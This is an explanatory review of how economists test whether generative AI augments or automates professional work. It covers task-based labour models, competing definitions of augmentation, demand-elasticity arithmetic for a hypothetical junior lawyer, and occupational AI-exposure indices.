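# Does Generative AI Augment or Automate Professional Work? How Researchers Test the Difference

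## Background: jobs as bundles of tasks

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other content in response to a request, usually in ordinary language. Lawyers, accountants, doctors and programmers now use it for part of their work. A job is made up of tasks, such as drafting a contract clause or answering a client's query. Automation means that AI carries out a task with little or no human help. Augmentation means that a person and AI carry out a task together, with the person doing a real part of the work. The same lawyer can use AI in both ways, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI augments or automates "legal work" without specifying the tasks.

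Since well before chatbots, economists have treated a job as a bundle of tasks and asked how a machine affects each one.

### The task view of work

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, wanted to explain why workplaces that adopted computers also came to employ more college graduates. They examined the tasks workers did rather than their education. They called a task "routine" if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. The word has little to do with how dull or frequent the task is. Most adults drive through city traffic without much thought, but they classed driving as non-routine because nobody could write down the rules for it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had given the reason decades earlier when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell."

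From this they predicted that computers would take over record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service. For legal writing, medical diagnosis, selling and managing they predicted the reverse: the person would go on doing the task, and the computer would make that person more productive. A thorough bibliographic search, for example, improves legal research. Their model puts both predictions in one line:

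Output = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

R is human labour on routine tasks, C is computer capital, N is human labour on non-routine tasks, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the non-routine part. R and C are added together, so a unit of computing can replace a unit of routine labour. N multiplies that sum, so more computing makes each hour of non-routine work worth more.

To test the model, Autor and colleagues matched official descriptions of occupations to US employment data from 1960 to 1998. They ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they contained in 1960, setting that year's average at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average had risen to the 62nd percentile for non-routine interactive tasks, such as managing and persuading, and fallen to the 44th for routine cognitive tasks. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest. This is a correlation,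 and they note that the ideal experiment would compare two identical economies, only one of which had cheap computers. The same pattern appeared within occupations as well as between them, so the tasks in a job can change over twenty years even if its title doesn't.

Later models add a rule for how firms assign tasks. *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), explains that the firm uses a worker or a machine for each task, whichever costs less. The firm cannot replace one task with more of another, because the product needs all of them. On a car assembly line, for example, extra welding does not make up for missing brakes. As machines improve or get cheaper, more tasks pass from workers to machines.

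In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) explain how automation affects the demand for labour. When machines take over tasks, firms need fewer people for those tasks, which is the displacement effect. Automation also lowers costs, so firms produce more and need more people for the remaining tasks, which is the productivity effect. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, which is the reinstatement effect. The net effect on demand for labour can be positive or negative. Demand is more likely to fall when a machine is only slightly better than the workers it replaces, because it displaces as many people as a much better machine would but raises productivity less. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of US employment over the three decades before their paper to a combination of faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower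 productivity growth.

To study jobs as bundles of tasks, researchers need a list of tasks. Most use *Task Statements*, a file in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. The file contains 18,838 short task descriptions. Each belongs to a single occupation and is labeled core or supplemental based on its relevance and importance to the job.

The list of tasks changes over time, though a list like this will always lag somewhat behind the work itself. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that the August 2026 release recorded emerging tasks for 49 occupations.

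### A junior lawyer with five tasks

A hypothetical junior lawyer works 40 hours a week on five tasks, all listed under "Lawyers" in O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search*. The hours below and AI's effect on them are invented.

| Task | Hours before AI | Hours with AI | Who does the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching legal and public records | 6 | 1 | AI; the lawyer looks over the result |
| Drafting contracts and other documents | 12 | 9 | Lawyer and AI together |
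| Analysing the probable outcome of a case | 8 | 8 | Lawyer |
| Interviewing clients and witnesses | 6 | 6 | Lawyer |
| Advising clients | 8 | 8 | Lawyer |
| Total | 40 | 32 | |

AI has automated the search, augmented the drafting and left three tasks unchanged. Whether the job as a whole counts as automated or augmented depends on how one weighs these effects, and researchers disagree about how to do that.

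In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) split production into steps smaller than tasks. A person does a step by hand or with help from AI, or AI runs several consecutive steps by itself in what they call a chain. Drafting a clause, for example, might consist of finding a precedent, adapting it, checking it against the client's instructions and sending it out. If AI does the first two steps without interruption and the lawyer does the rest, the task looks augmented although half of its steps are automated.

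### Who does the task, and who keeps the job

The lawyer now does in 32 hours what used to take 40, so output per hour has risen by 25%. Whether law firms will want more or fewer junior lawyers as a result is a separate question from who does the searching and drafting, though public discussion often confuses the two. Economists call AI a substitute for a kind of worker if it lowers demand for that worker, and a complement if it raises it.

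The missing piece is how customers respond to a lower price. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out the arithmetic for the textile industry, and it carries over to any trade where labour is the only cost and competition forces prices down in step with costs:

1. Output equals A × L, where L is the number of workers and A is output per worker.
2. The price equals w/A, where w is the wage. If A rises by a quarter, the price falls by a fifth.
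3. Customers buy a quantity D that depends on the price, so the industry needs L = D/A workers.

A rise in A therefore pulls employment in two directions. Each unit of output takes less labour, but the lower price brings in more orders. The balance depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e stays constant and wages do not move, employment changes by a factor of A^(e − 1). For an industry with 100 junior lawyers and A = 1.25, that gives:

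| Elasticity e | Price | Work sold | Junior lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | down 20% | up 12% | 89 |
| 1 | down 20% | up 25% | 100 |
| 2 | down 20% | up 56% | 125 |

Employment falls by about 11% in the top row and rises by 25% in the bottom one, although the tool and the time saved are the same. The formula has no term for whether the saving came from automation or augmentation, so augmentation can reduce employment and automating some of the tasks can increase it. If AI only helped with the drafting, the week's work would take 37 hours, A would be 1.08, and at an elasticity of 0.5 about 4% of the jobs would be lost, even though people still did every task. If AI only took over the search, A would be 1.14, and at an elasticity of 2 the industry would employ 14% more lawyers.

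This result depends on several assumptions. If law firms kept the savings instead of cutting their fees, clients would have no reason to buy more, and 80 lawyers would do the work of 100. If salaries were only part of a firm's costs, the price would fall by less than a fifth. The formula also describes workers who become more productive. As Bessen points out, it does not cover a machine that does the entire job, because extra orders then bring no extra work for people.

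The elasticity of demand also changes over the life of an industry. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills kept hiring. Eventually most people had about as much cloth as they wanted. Mills weaving broad cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes some of the loss to foreign trade, but most of the decline in manufacturing jobs to technology and changing demand.

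Software may still be in the early phase. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, calculates that output per US developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025 while total output grew by about 9.3%. The US gained over 400,000 developers after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. This is consistent with elastic demand, but three years is a short period, and customers may have bought more software for reasons other than its price. The outcome for the junior lawyer depends on how much more legal work clients would order at four-fifths of the fee, which is hard to infer from cloth and software.

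### What holds a job together

The arithmetic also assumes that the job stays in one piece. An employer could break it up, give the interviews to someone cheaper and hire fewer lawyers for the rest. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that counting the tasks AI can do goes wrong here, because labour markets price jobs, and AI's effect on a job depends on how costly it is to separate its tasks. In a law firm, for example, whoever takes over half a case has to reconstruct what the previous person knew. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a 2026 working paper, includes this cost in its model of where one job ends and the next begins.

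Radiology is the usual example of a bundle of tasks that AI has not broken up. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists. According to the summary of a recent talk at Princeton, the specialty is now hiring at record levels and is among the best paid in medicine because, besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide the hard cases. But one specialty cannot show how much of this outcome is due to the bundling of tasks and how much to growing demand for scans.

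When AI automates one task in a job, the remaining tasks matter more. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, conclude from this that the effect on a worker's wage depends on the worker's whole range of skills. If AI takes over searching, a junior lawyer hired for doing it quickly and carefully loses an advantage, while a colleague who is good with clients gains one. The same can happen between ranks. *AI is making the partner the new bottleneck in law firms* (2026), an opinion article in Canadian Lawyer, argues that AI is absorbing the work firms once gave to juniors and that senior lawyers' judgement has become the scarce resource. If that is right, AI could substitute for juniors and complement partners in the same firm. This is one trade magazine's view, and checking it would require hiring figures for each rank.

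In the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) treats it as an open question whether economists can think of AI simply as automating tasks or need a richer notion of a job, given that the same task can play different roles in different occupations.

### Why generative AI reopened the question

The 2003 theory was reassuring for professionals. Their work was mostly non-routine and software needed explicit rules, so computers mostly helped them. But Autor and colleagues qualified this with the word "yet", and noted in a footnote that pattern-recognising software such as neural networks was under development, though it had played little role so far. Speech recognition at the time could handle words and short phrases but hardly conversation.

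Language models learn implicit rules from vast amounts of text, so nobody has to write the rules down first. This removes the earlier reason for thinking that non-routine tasks were safe from automation. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks no longer shows which ones AI can take over, and they propose classifying tasks as simple or complex instead. For example, chatbots now do legal writing on request, a task the 2003 paper listed among those where computers would strengthen the worker.

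Lawyers will not necessarily fare as bank clerks did, but the old reason for expecting them to fare differently no longer holds, so any prediction now needs evidence. A 2026 review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, judges the findings on labour demand so far to be inconclusive. One difficulty it identifies is that researchers measure AI's reach in ways that give conflicting results. It also notes that studies of existing occupations miss the jobs that AI may create.

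Researchers have several tests at their disposal. Some bear on who does the task and others on what happens to demand for the worker, and they run from the single task outward to the whole labour market:

1. Fix a definition of automation and augmentation that data could contradict.
2. Score an occupation's tasks by whether AI could do them or speed them up. The share that qualifies is the occupation's exposure.
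3. Read usage records, meaning stored conversations or sessions with an AI system, to see how people divide the work with it.
4. Run experiments that compare a person alone, AI alone and the two together.
5. Follow the work inside firms after AI arrives.
6. Read job adverts and freelance contracts for changes in what employers will pay for.
7. Compare employment in occupations with high and low exposure.
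8. Compare firms that have begun to use AI with firms that have not.

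## Choosing a definition that can be tested

A definition of augmentation is testable if a researcher can say in advance what would show that a particular use of AI does not fit it. Many definitions make this hard because they combine three separate questions: how a person and a machine divide the work, whether the machine does anything people could not already do, and whether workers end up better off. The rival definitions also reflect their proponents' different aims. Some proponents advise managers, while others want to change what engineers build or what governments tax.

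### How the division of work shifts

*Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) makes the simplest distinction between automation and augmentation, based on whether a machine takes over a task or people work closely with the machine to do it.

They were answering three business books: *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, *Only Humans Need Apply* by Thomas Davenport and Julia Kirby, and *Human + Machine* by Paul Daugherty and James Wilson. All three advise firms to put augmentation first. Davenport and Kirby called it the only path to a lasting competitive advantage, and Daugherty and Wilson predicted that the gains from automation would eventually stall. In these books, a firm chooses between automation and augmentation for each task. It automates routine, well-structured tasks and uses augmentation for ambiguous ones, which need a person's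 intuition and common sense.

Raisch and Krakowski accept this for a single task at a single moment. They think it breaks down once one watches for longer or looks at the neighbouring tasks, and they call the result the automation–augmentation paradox. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can write down the rules for most managerial tasks at the outset, so the firm has its experts work on them with a machine.
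2. The experts and the machine learn from each other. The experts supply examples, throw out spurious patterns and correct the model.
3. Sometimes the model becomes good enough to run alone, and the firm takes people off the task.
4. This changes the tasks on either side. People now have to set the machine's objectives beforehand and choose among its results afterwards, so those tasks become augmented.
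5. Conditions change, the model goes out of date, and the experts return to rework it.

The fragrance company Symrise is their fullest example. Its master perfumers spent two years working with an AI system that searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between ingredients and types of customer. The perfumers confirmed some links, rejected others and added their own. Symrise then let the system generate new formulas by itself. The perfumers now start by entering the customer's wishes and finish by choosing a formula and adjusting its dosages with the machine, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

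At JP Morgan Chase, personnel managers worked with a system for a year to find fair and reliable predictors of applicants' job performance. The bank then automated the assessment and left the final selection to the managers. There is less evidence for step 5. Raisch and Krakowski expect the bank to need its experts again once bankers require data-science skills that old staff records do not cover, but they do not report that this has happened.

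They use the same argument to predict that a firm which commits only to automation or only to augmentation will get stuck with that choice. A firm that only automates saves money at first. Then its rivals copy it, its staff lose the skills they would need to change the process, and it can no longer easily do anything else. A firm that only augments keeps paying for slow and uncertain learning, and after a failure its managers may spend even more to justify what they have already spent.

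Firms that combine automation and augmentation should do better. The Swiss bank UBS automated fund-transfer requests that had taken a banker 45 minutes each, and the bankers used the time saved to develop trading strategies with another AI tool. Unilever automated the first assessment of job applicants, kept people in the final selection, and reported saving 70,000 person-days of interviews and assessments.

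These are success stories, several of them from the business press, with no comparison firms that took only one side. The word "sometimes" in step 3 also protects the theory, because a task that firms automate after two years fits it and so does a task that stays augmented for twenty. It needs sharper claims before data can contradict it. Any of these observations would count against it:

- Tasks that people share with AI are no more likely to become automated over the next few years than similar tasks that people do alone.
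- After a firm automates a task, people on the neighbouring tasks work with AI no more than they did before.
- Firms that only automate, or only augment, perform as well over five years as similar firms that mix the two.
- A firm runs a complex managerial process from end to end without people, which Raisch and Krakowski considered impossible in the foreseeable future.

One of their reasons for that last prediction was that a machine is limited to the specific task for which it was trained. That reason has held up poorly. Two years later, *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) cited a single model, GPT-4, that performed at human level on a wide range of professional and academic tests, including a bar exam. General models also cast doubt on the first three steps because they are already trained when a firm starts using them. A law firm can hand over some of its drafting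 in the week it buys a licence, without a year of joint work first. Other reasons have held up better, such as the need for somebody to take responsibility for a decision, although that need depends on law and custom as much as on technology.

In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) use much the same two definitions in a mathematical model of when to automate and when to augment. If people and AI are good at different tasks, the firm should automate more and move its people to the tasks they do better. If people and AI do better on the same task together than apart, it should augment more. They checked the model with data from an experiment in which people classified images with and without AI support. In the best arrangement, AI handled the relatively easy images alone, people handled the difficult ones alone, and the two worked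 together on images they classified about equally well. Automation and augmentation were therefore both useful within one kind of work, and a blanket rule to augment first would have wasted people's time on the easy images.

### Bargaining power

Brynjolfsson, a co-author of one of the three business books, later argued for augmentation on the basis of power rather than company performance. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that imitating people has been the goal of AI research ever since, and that this goal leads engineers to build substitutes for workers. He defines the terms by capability, so AI augments people when it lets them do things they never could before, and automates when it replicates what they can already do.

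The argument is that an employer cannot own what is in a worker's head, so a firm that needs that knowledge has to deal with the worker, who can ask for better pay and a say in decisions. Once the knowledge is in a machine, the machine's owner can copy it, sell it and concentrate it in a few hands, and the worker loses bargaining power. The trap is that economic power tends to bring political power, so the people who lose out may then have no way to improve their position. Redistribution would not fully solve the problem, because people living on it would depend on whoever controls the technology.

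Brynjolfsson thinks the market produces too much automation for three reasons. Researchers like to copy human skills because people have already shown that the task is feasible. Managers can replace a person with a machine in one task without redesigning the business. American tax law also favors automation. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. If two ventures each used AI to make a billion dollars, one with a thousand employees and the other with none, the second would generate far less tax revenue.

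He also argues that augmentation is worth more in the long run. If the legendary inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but nothing like modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from goods and services that did not exist at the time.

Brynjolfsson concedes that most technologies have elements of both automation and augmentation, and that the outcome depends heavily on how people use them. In an endnote he adds that the distinction between complements and substitutes is clear in theory but trickier in practice. This is why he prefers broad tax and training incentives to having officials pick the right technologies. It also means that researchers can't determine whether a tool automates or augments work just by inspecting the tool.

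A second problem is that he treats augmentation and complementarity as the same thing, when one can occur without the other. AI could enable every junior lawyer to draft contracts that were previously beyond them, but if demand is inelastic, clients might still need fewer junior lawyers.

### One group's task, another group's opening

Agrawal and colleagues object that the capability definition leaves out differences between workers. They build a small model, adapted from one of Acemoglu's, in which a product needs equal amounts of two tasks:

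Y = min(y₁, y₂)

Task 1 takes a scarce skill, and anyone can do task 2. Before AI, splitting the job between two people causes too much loss in coordination, so firms hire only skilled workers, who spend one hour on each task and produce one unit. Then AI becomes able to do task 1 at a cost of c per unit. Now anyone can spend both hours on task 2. Splitting the job still wastes a fraction β of the output, so each worker, skilled or not, yields

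2 × (1 − β) × (1 − c)

Suppose there are 100 skilled workers and 200 others, each of whom could earn 0.4 units for two hours of self-employment, and that β is 0.4 and c is 0.25. Before AI, a skilled worker earns between 0.4 and 1 unit, depending on bargaining, and the other 200 have no jobs in the industry. With AI, each worker yields 0.9 units, and if firms compete for workers, all 300 earn that much. The industry's total pay rises from at most 100 units to 270. A skilled worker who used to earn the full unit loses a tenth of it, while the others earn more than twice the 0.4 they could make in self-employment.

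Without the 200 others, adopting AI would lower the total from 100 to 90. Firms would not adopt it, but they could still use the threat of adoption to push down skilled workers' pay. This is a version of Brynjolfsson's trap, and it comes out of the same equations with only the number of others changed.

Agrawal and colleagues apply this to medicine. The United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons in 2021 and 3 million for registered nurses. Software that diagnoses illness would replace doctors' scarcest skill, but it could also let nurses and paramedics do work that is now closed to them. Machine translation threatens translators' jobs, but it also raised exports by eBay sellers by 17.5%. Computers and the internet count as augmentation on the capability definition because they did things no person could do, yet they displaced clerks and bookkeepers and mostly helped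 people who were already well paid.

This is a good answer to the claim that automation must widen inequality, but it is weaker on bargaining power. Workers gain in the model because firms have to compete for them, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that owners of AI might have enough market power to keep the gains. The nurses' new careers are also hypothetical, and would presumably require changes to the rules on who may diagnose.

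### Defining by what happens to workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, put the outcome into the definition itself. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types, mostly with examples from an electrician's work:

| Type of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
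|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for experienced workers | Ambiguous |
| New-task-creating | Fibre optics, which need new installation skills | Up | Yes |

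The top row is ambiguous because the price of an installation may fall faster than the electrician's output rises.

Acemoglu and colleagues also imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first directs an untrained person through each repair. The second analyzes a trained mechanic's photographs and data and recommends tests. The third helps mechanics move into spacecraft maintenance, which has hardly any existing workers to undercut. A person and a machine work together in all three cases, so all three count as augmentation on a loose reading of Raisch and Krakowski's definition. Yet the first tool makes the mechanic's training worthless, and Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to lower mechanics' pay even if airlines hire more of them.

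Their case for pro-worker AI is partly that AI will often make a better collaborator than a replacement. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, whereas a stethoscope helps a doctor without being infallible. That argument weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes. They also argue that incentives favour automation, because leading firms see more profit in automating expertise than in extending it, and the AI field treats machines that surpass people as its highest goal. According to The Hamilton Project, the Brookings programme that published the essay, Acemoglu warned at an event about it that AI is not moving towards creating new tasks. *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026), a July opinion article in The Atlantic, again calls for steering the technology away from excessive automation.

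Joshua Gans, one of the economists who replied to Brynjolfsson, thinks this definition contains a contradiction. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he points out that expertise commands a high price partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to more people will tend to lower that price. Universal schooling lowered the price of literacy for the few who could already read, yet nobody calls schools anti-worker. Gans also doubts that anyone can predict the effect from the technology. An AI teaching aid, for example, might make teachers' skills more valuable, or it might let many more people teach.

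The contradiction is less serious than it sounds, because Acemoglu and colleagues already class tools that spread existing expertise as ambiguous. Prediction is a harder problem. A manager choosing between two products can only forecast whether pay for a certain expertise will rise, while a researcher can check afterwards whether it did and, with a good comparison group, might be able to attribute the rise to the tool.

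### Six conditions, and whether anyone can measure them

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from a workshop of academics, companies and Singaporean officials, sets a stricter standard. The standard applies to a whole workflow, meaning the sequence of tasks, hand-offs and approvals that leads to a result, because AI can save an hour of drafting but add an hour of checking later. A workflow counts as genuine augmentation only if it meets six conditions. The last column below illustrates how each condition might be measured and is not part of the paper's framework.

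| Condition | What it requires | Sign of failure | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable net value | Gains remain after counting checks, rework and recovery from errors | The work has only moved elsewhere | Hours across the whole workflow |
| Meaningful human control | People have the skill, time, information and authority to overrule AI | Approval becomes a ceremony | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
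| Clear accountability and recovery | Named people own decisions, and a fallback exists | Errors have no owner, or an outage stops work | Error logs and practice outages |
| Deepening learning | Workers still build expertise and judgement | Workers depend on AI's output | Repeated skill tests without AI |
| Career pathways | Entry-level jobs and routes to promotion survive | Junior roles disappear | Years of hiring and promotion records |
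| Job purpose | Workers keep motivation and agency | AI gets the desirable tasks | Repeated staff surveys |

An organisation can check control, accountability and net value when it introduces the system and at regular reviews. It needs to observe learning, careers and purpose repeatedly, and these in turn affect control. The tasks easiest to hand to AI tend to be frequent, well defined and easy to check, and junior staff learn to spot mistakes by doing these same tasks. A law firm could therefore pass every check in the first year and fail later because no one has learned enough to review the contracts.

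Wu and colleagues test the idea on Singapore, which has unusually good labour statistics. There, 28.5% of firms reported adopting AI, and 70.7% of those reported higher worker productivity. Firms more often reported redesigning roles (18.9%) than cutting staff (6.2%). But Wu and colleagues conclude that these figures do not establish lasting net value, because the figures leave out the full cost of checking, rework and unofficial AI use.

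There is even less evidence on careers. Entry-level openings for professionals, managers, executives and technicians rose from 32,500 in December 2025 to 32,800 in March 2026, but researchers can infer almost nothing from this about what happens to those workers over ten years.

To fill the gaps, they propose keeping workflow records of what AI may do, where people review it, what went wrong and how much total effort the work took, including repairs. For a social survey, they suggest comparing a fixed questionnaire, a human interviewer and an AI interviewer. Researchers would track the quality of the answers, how respondents felt and how long they themselves spent reviewing the results.

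So most of the conditions can be measured, though in many cases nobody is collecting the data yet. But they lack thresholds. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors, for example, it is unclear whether their approval is meaningful or only a formality. Wu and colleagues reasonably leave these limits to each sector, but until someone sets them, two auditors could examine the same workflow and disagree about whether it meets the conditions.

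A bigger drawback for research is that the framework includes good results for workers in its definition of augmentation, so a study that adopts it can never find that augmentation harms workers. If a way of sharing work between people and AI closed off junior jobs, it would no longer count as augmentation. This definition is fine for a checklist that a firm uses to audit itself. But to find out whether working alongside AI is good for people, a researcher needs to define augmentation by who does the work and measure the consequences separately.

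### From "augmentation" to "complementary usage"

A team at Stanford that tracks American payroll records changed its vocabulary in 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compare employment across occupations according to how people use AI in them, and find declines for young workers mainly where the use is automating. They take their data from the AI company Anthropic, which sorts conversations with its model Claude into "automative" and "augmentative" uses. Earlier versions of the paper kept these words. The August 2026 version writes "automation" and "complementary usage", and a footnote explains that labour-augmenting change already has a formal meaning in the theory of economic growth:

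Output = F(K, A × L)

In the production function F(K, AL), K is capital, L is the number of workers, and A is a multiplier on their labour. Labour-augmenting change is a rise in A, whether it comes from working alongside AI or from handing it tasks, and it can raise or lower workers' pay. Acemoglu and colleagues use the term in a similar sense when they call a cable stripper labour-augmenting. An economist who read that a conversation was "augmentative" could easily think the claim was about A.

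The new term avoids that confusion but risks another, because "complementary" describes an effect on demand for workers, while Anthropic's data only record how a user and Claude divided the work in a conversation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they use the classification as an estimate of whether AI is a substitute or a complement. If a lawyer drafts a contract with Claude line by line, that still counts as complementary usage even if the firm hires fewer lawyers as a result. Employment data are needed to test whether this style of use goes with higher demand for workers.

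### Unit, time span and whose outcome

Much of the disagreement arises because people look at different things over different periods. A study therefore has to state its unit, such as a task, workflow, job, firm or occupation. It has to state its time span, because the work of Symrise's perfumers would have looked like augmentation in the second year and partly like automation in the third. It also has to state whose outcome it measures, because experienced workers, newcomers, customers and owners can fare differently.

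London taxis show how much the unit matters. Since 1865 drivers have had to pass a test on the city's road network called the Knowledge, and most studied for three or four years to do it. Digital maps now give the best route to anyone with a phone. This is older technology than generative AI, but it has had time to play out. Agrawal and colleagues describe what followed, using American figures for the number of drivers:

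| Unit | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Task: finding the route | Software does it | Automation |
| Workflow: one trip | Software navigates and a person drives | Augmentation |
| Job: professional taxi driver | Knowing the streets is no longer scarce, and pay has fallen | Substitute |
| Occupation: everyone who drives passengers for pay | About 200,000 US taxi and limousine drivers in 2018; by 2023, over ten times as many people drove for Uber alone | Complement |

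All four labels are defensible. The bottom one is the weakest, because a headcount treats someone who drives on Saturday nights the same as a full-time driver, and because Uber's growth owed a lot to its dispatch software as well as to maps. People who report only the top row will disagree with people who report only the bottom row about whether the technology was good for drivers, and more data on either row will not settle the disagreement.

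For the junior lawyer, a testable claim might read: "Over the next twelve months, junior lawyers at this firm will spend fewer hours on each contract but still write or change at least a fifth of its clauses, and the firm will hire as many of them as it did last year." The clause count tests for augmentation, and anyone can dispute the one-fifth threshold beforehand. The hiring figure separately tests whether AI lowered the firm's demand for junior lawyers, but it cannot by itself rule out other causes of a drop in hiring, such as a bad year for mergers.

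## Scoring tasks by what AI could do

An exposure score rests on judgements about what AI could do with each task on a list. It can therefore be ready before the firm has bought a licence, whereas checking the claim about the junior lawyer takes a year of records. This has made exposure scores a common starting point for research and policy. They are also easy to misread, because most don't indicate who would do the task or what would happen to the worker.

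### From a task list to an occupation's score

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, set the pattern that many later scores follow. The team, mostly from OpenAI, took O*NET's list, which then had 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task they asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. Quality counted as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. There were three main labels:

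- **No exposure (E0):** the model saves little time or makes the work worse.
- **Direct exposure (E1):** the model alone, through a chat window, at least halves the time.
- **Exposure with added software (E2):** the model alone does not halve the time, but software that somebody could build on top of it would.

Raters gave tasks that depend on images a separate label, E3, which the analysis counts as E2. Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The human raters knew language models well but mostly had no experience of the occupations, which Eloundou and colleagues list as a weakness.

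An occupation's score is an average over its tasks, with O*NET's core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones. E2 tasks pose a problem because the software may never appear, so there are three versions of the score:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the weighted shares of tasks with each label. α is a lower bound, β gives half credit to tasks that need software somebody still has to build, and ζ is an upper bound. On the human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 on α, 0.30 on β and 0.46 on ζ. The 2024 journal version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates that language models with simple interfaces could affect more than half the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs, rising to just over 46% of jobs with added software.

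The junior lawyer's week shows how much depends on the details. AI saved five-sixths of the search time but a quarter of the drafting time, so only the search passes the 50% test. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, set the bar at 25% for their British index, which would let the drafting in as well. Suppose the search needs software connected to legal databases (E2) and the drafting needs only a chat window (E1). The lawyer's score is then:

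| Threshold and weighting | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time saving, all five tasks equal | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50% time saving, tasks weighted by hours | 0 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 25% time saving, all five tasks equal | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 25% time saving, tasks weighted by hours | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The higher threshold excludes the one task that the lawyer and AI do together. Eloundou and colleagues chose 50% because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates and because raters could easily interpret that figure. They also noticed that whether a task met this threshold corresponded closely to whether AI could do the core of the task or nearly all of it. The rubric therefore tends to select tasks that a firm could automate, but it doesn't measure whether the firm would.

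Eloundou and colleagues state that they measure exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". A drafting task would get the same label whether a lawyer used AI to halve the drafting time or a firm handed the drafting over to AI entirely. Readers still tend to interpret the scores as measuring one or the other. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues lists them among measures of AI's potential to replace labour, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) treats them as the share of tasks exposed to "LLM automation".

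### Attempts to separate automation from augmentation

The 2025 index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, gives each task a score from 0 to 1 for how far generative AI could perform it. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which reuses the data, counts 3,265 task scores in 427 occupations. The ILO classifies each occupation by the mean of its task scores and by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they lie from the mean, according to eTrade for all, a website with an interactive version of the index. The top class, Gradient 4, is for occupations with a high mean and little variation. AI could do most of the tasks in those jobs, leaving few for a person. If some tasks score high and others low, AI could take over some of the work, but a person would still have the rest to do.

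About 25% of the world's workers have jobs with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3% have jobs in the most exposed class, according to a summary on an EU website, *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025). One weakness of the index is that it counts every task in an occupation equally, because the international list of occupations doesn't weight tasks. If AI can do nine small tasks in a job but not the tenth, which fills most of the week, the job will look far more automatable than it is.

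Researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) adjust a job's exposure to AI for features that protect the human role. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the IMF researchers use O*NET's data on work environments to find jobs in which mistakes are serious and people are unlikely to leave a machine unsupervised, such as flying an aeroplane. High exposure suggests that AI will assist workers in these protected jobs and replace workers in jobs without such protection. Workers near the top of the earnings distribution tend to have high exposure and high protection, so AI could widen the gap between their pay and everyone else's. But rating a job as protected is a forecast, because firms may become more willing to leave AI unsupervised.

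Researchers can also use patents to score tasks without asking anyone's opinion. The economist Michael Webb extracted verb-noun pairs from the titles of AI patents, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. He treated a large overlap as high exposure. Autor and co-authors also compared patents with what an occupation produces. They count a patent that resembles the occupation's tasks as a sign of automation and one that resembles its output as a sign of augmentation. A patent for software that checks contracts might overlap with a lawyer's tasks, while one for a new kind of digital asset might give lawyers a new subject for contracts.

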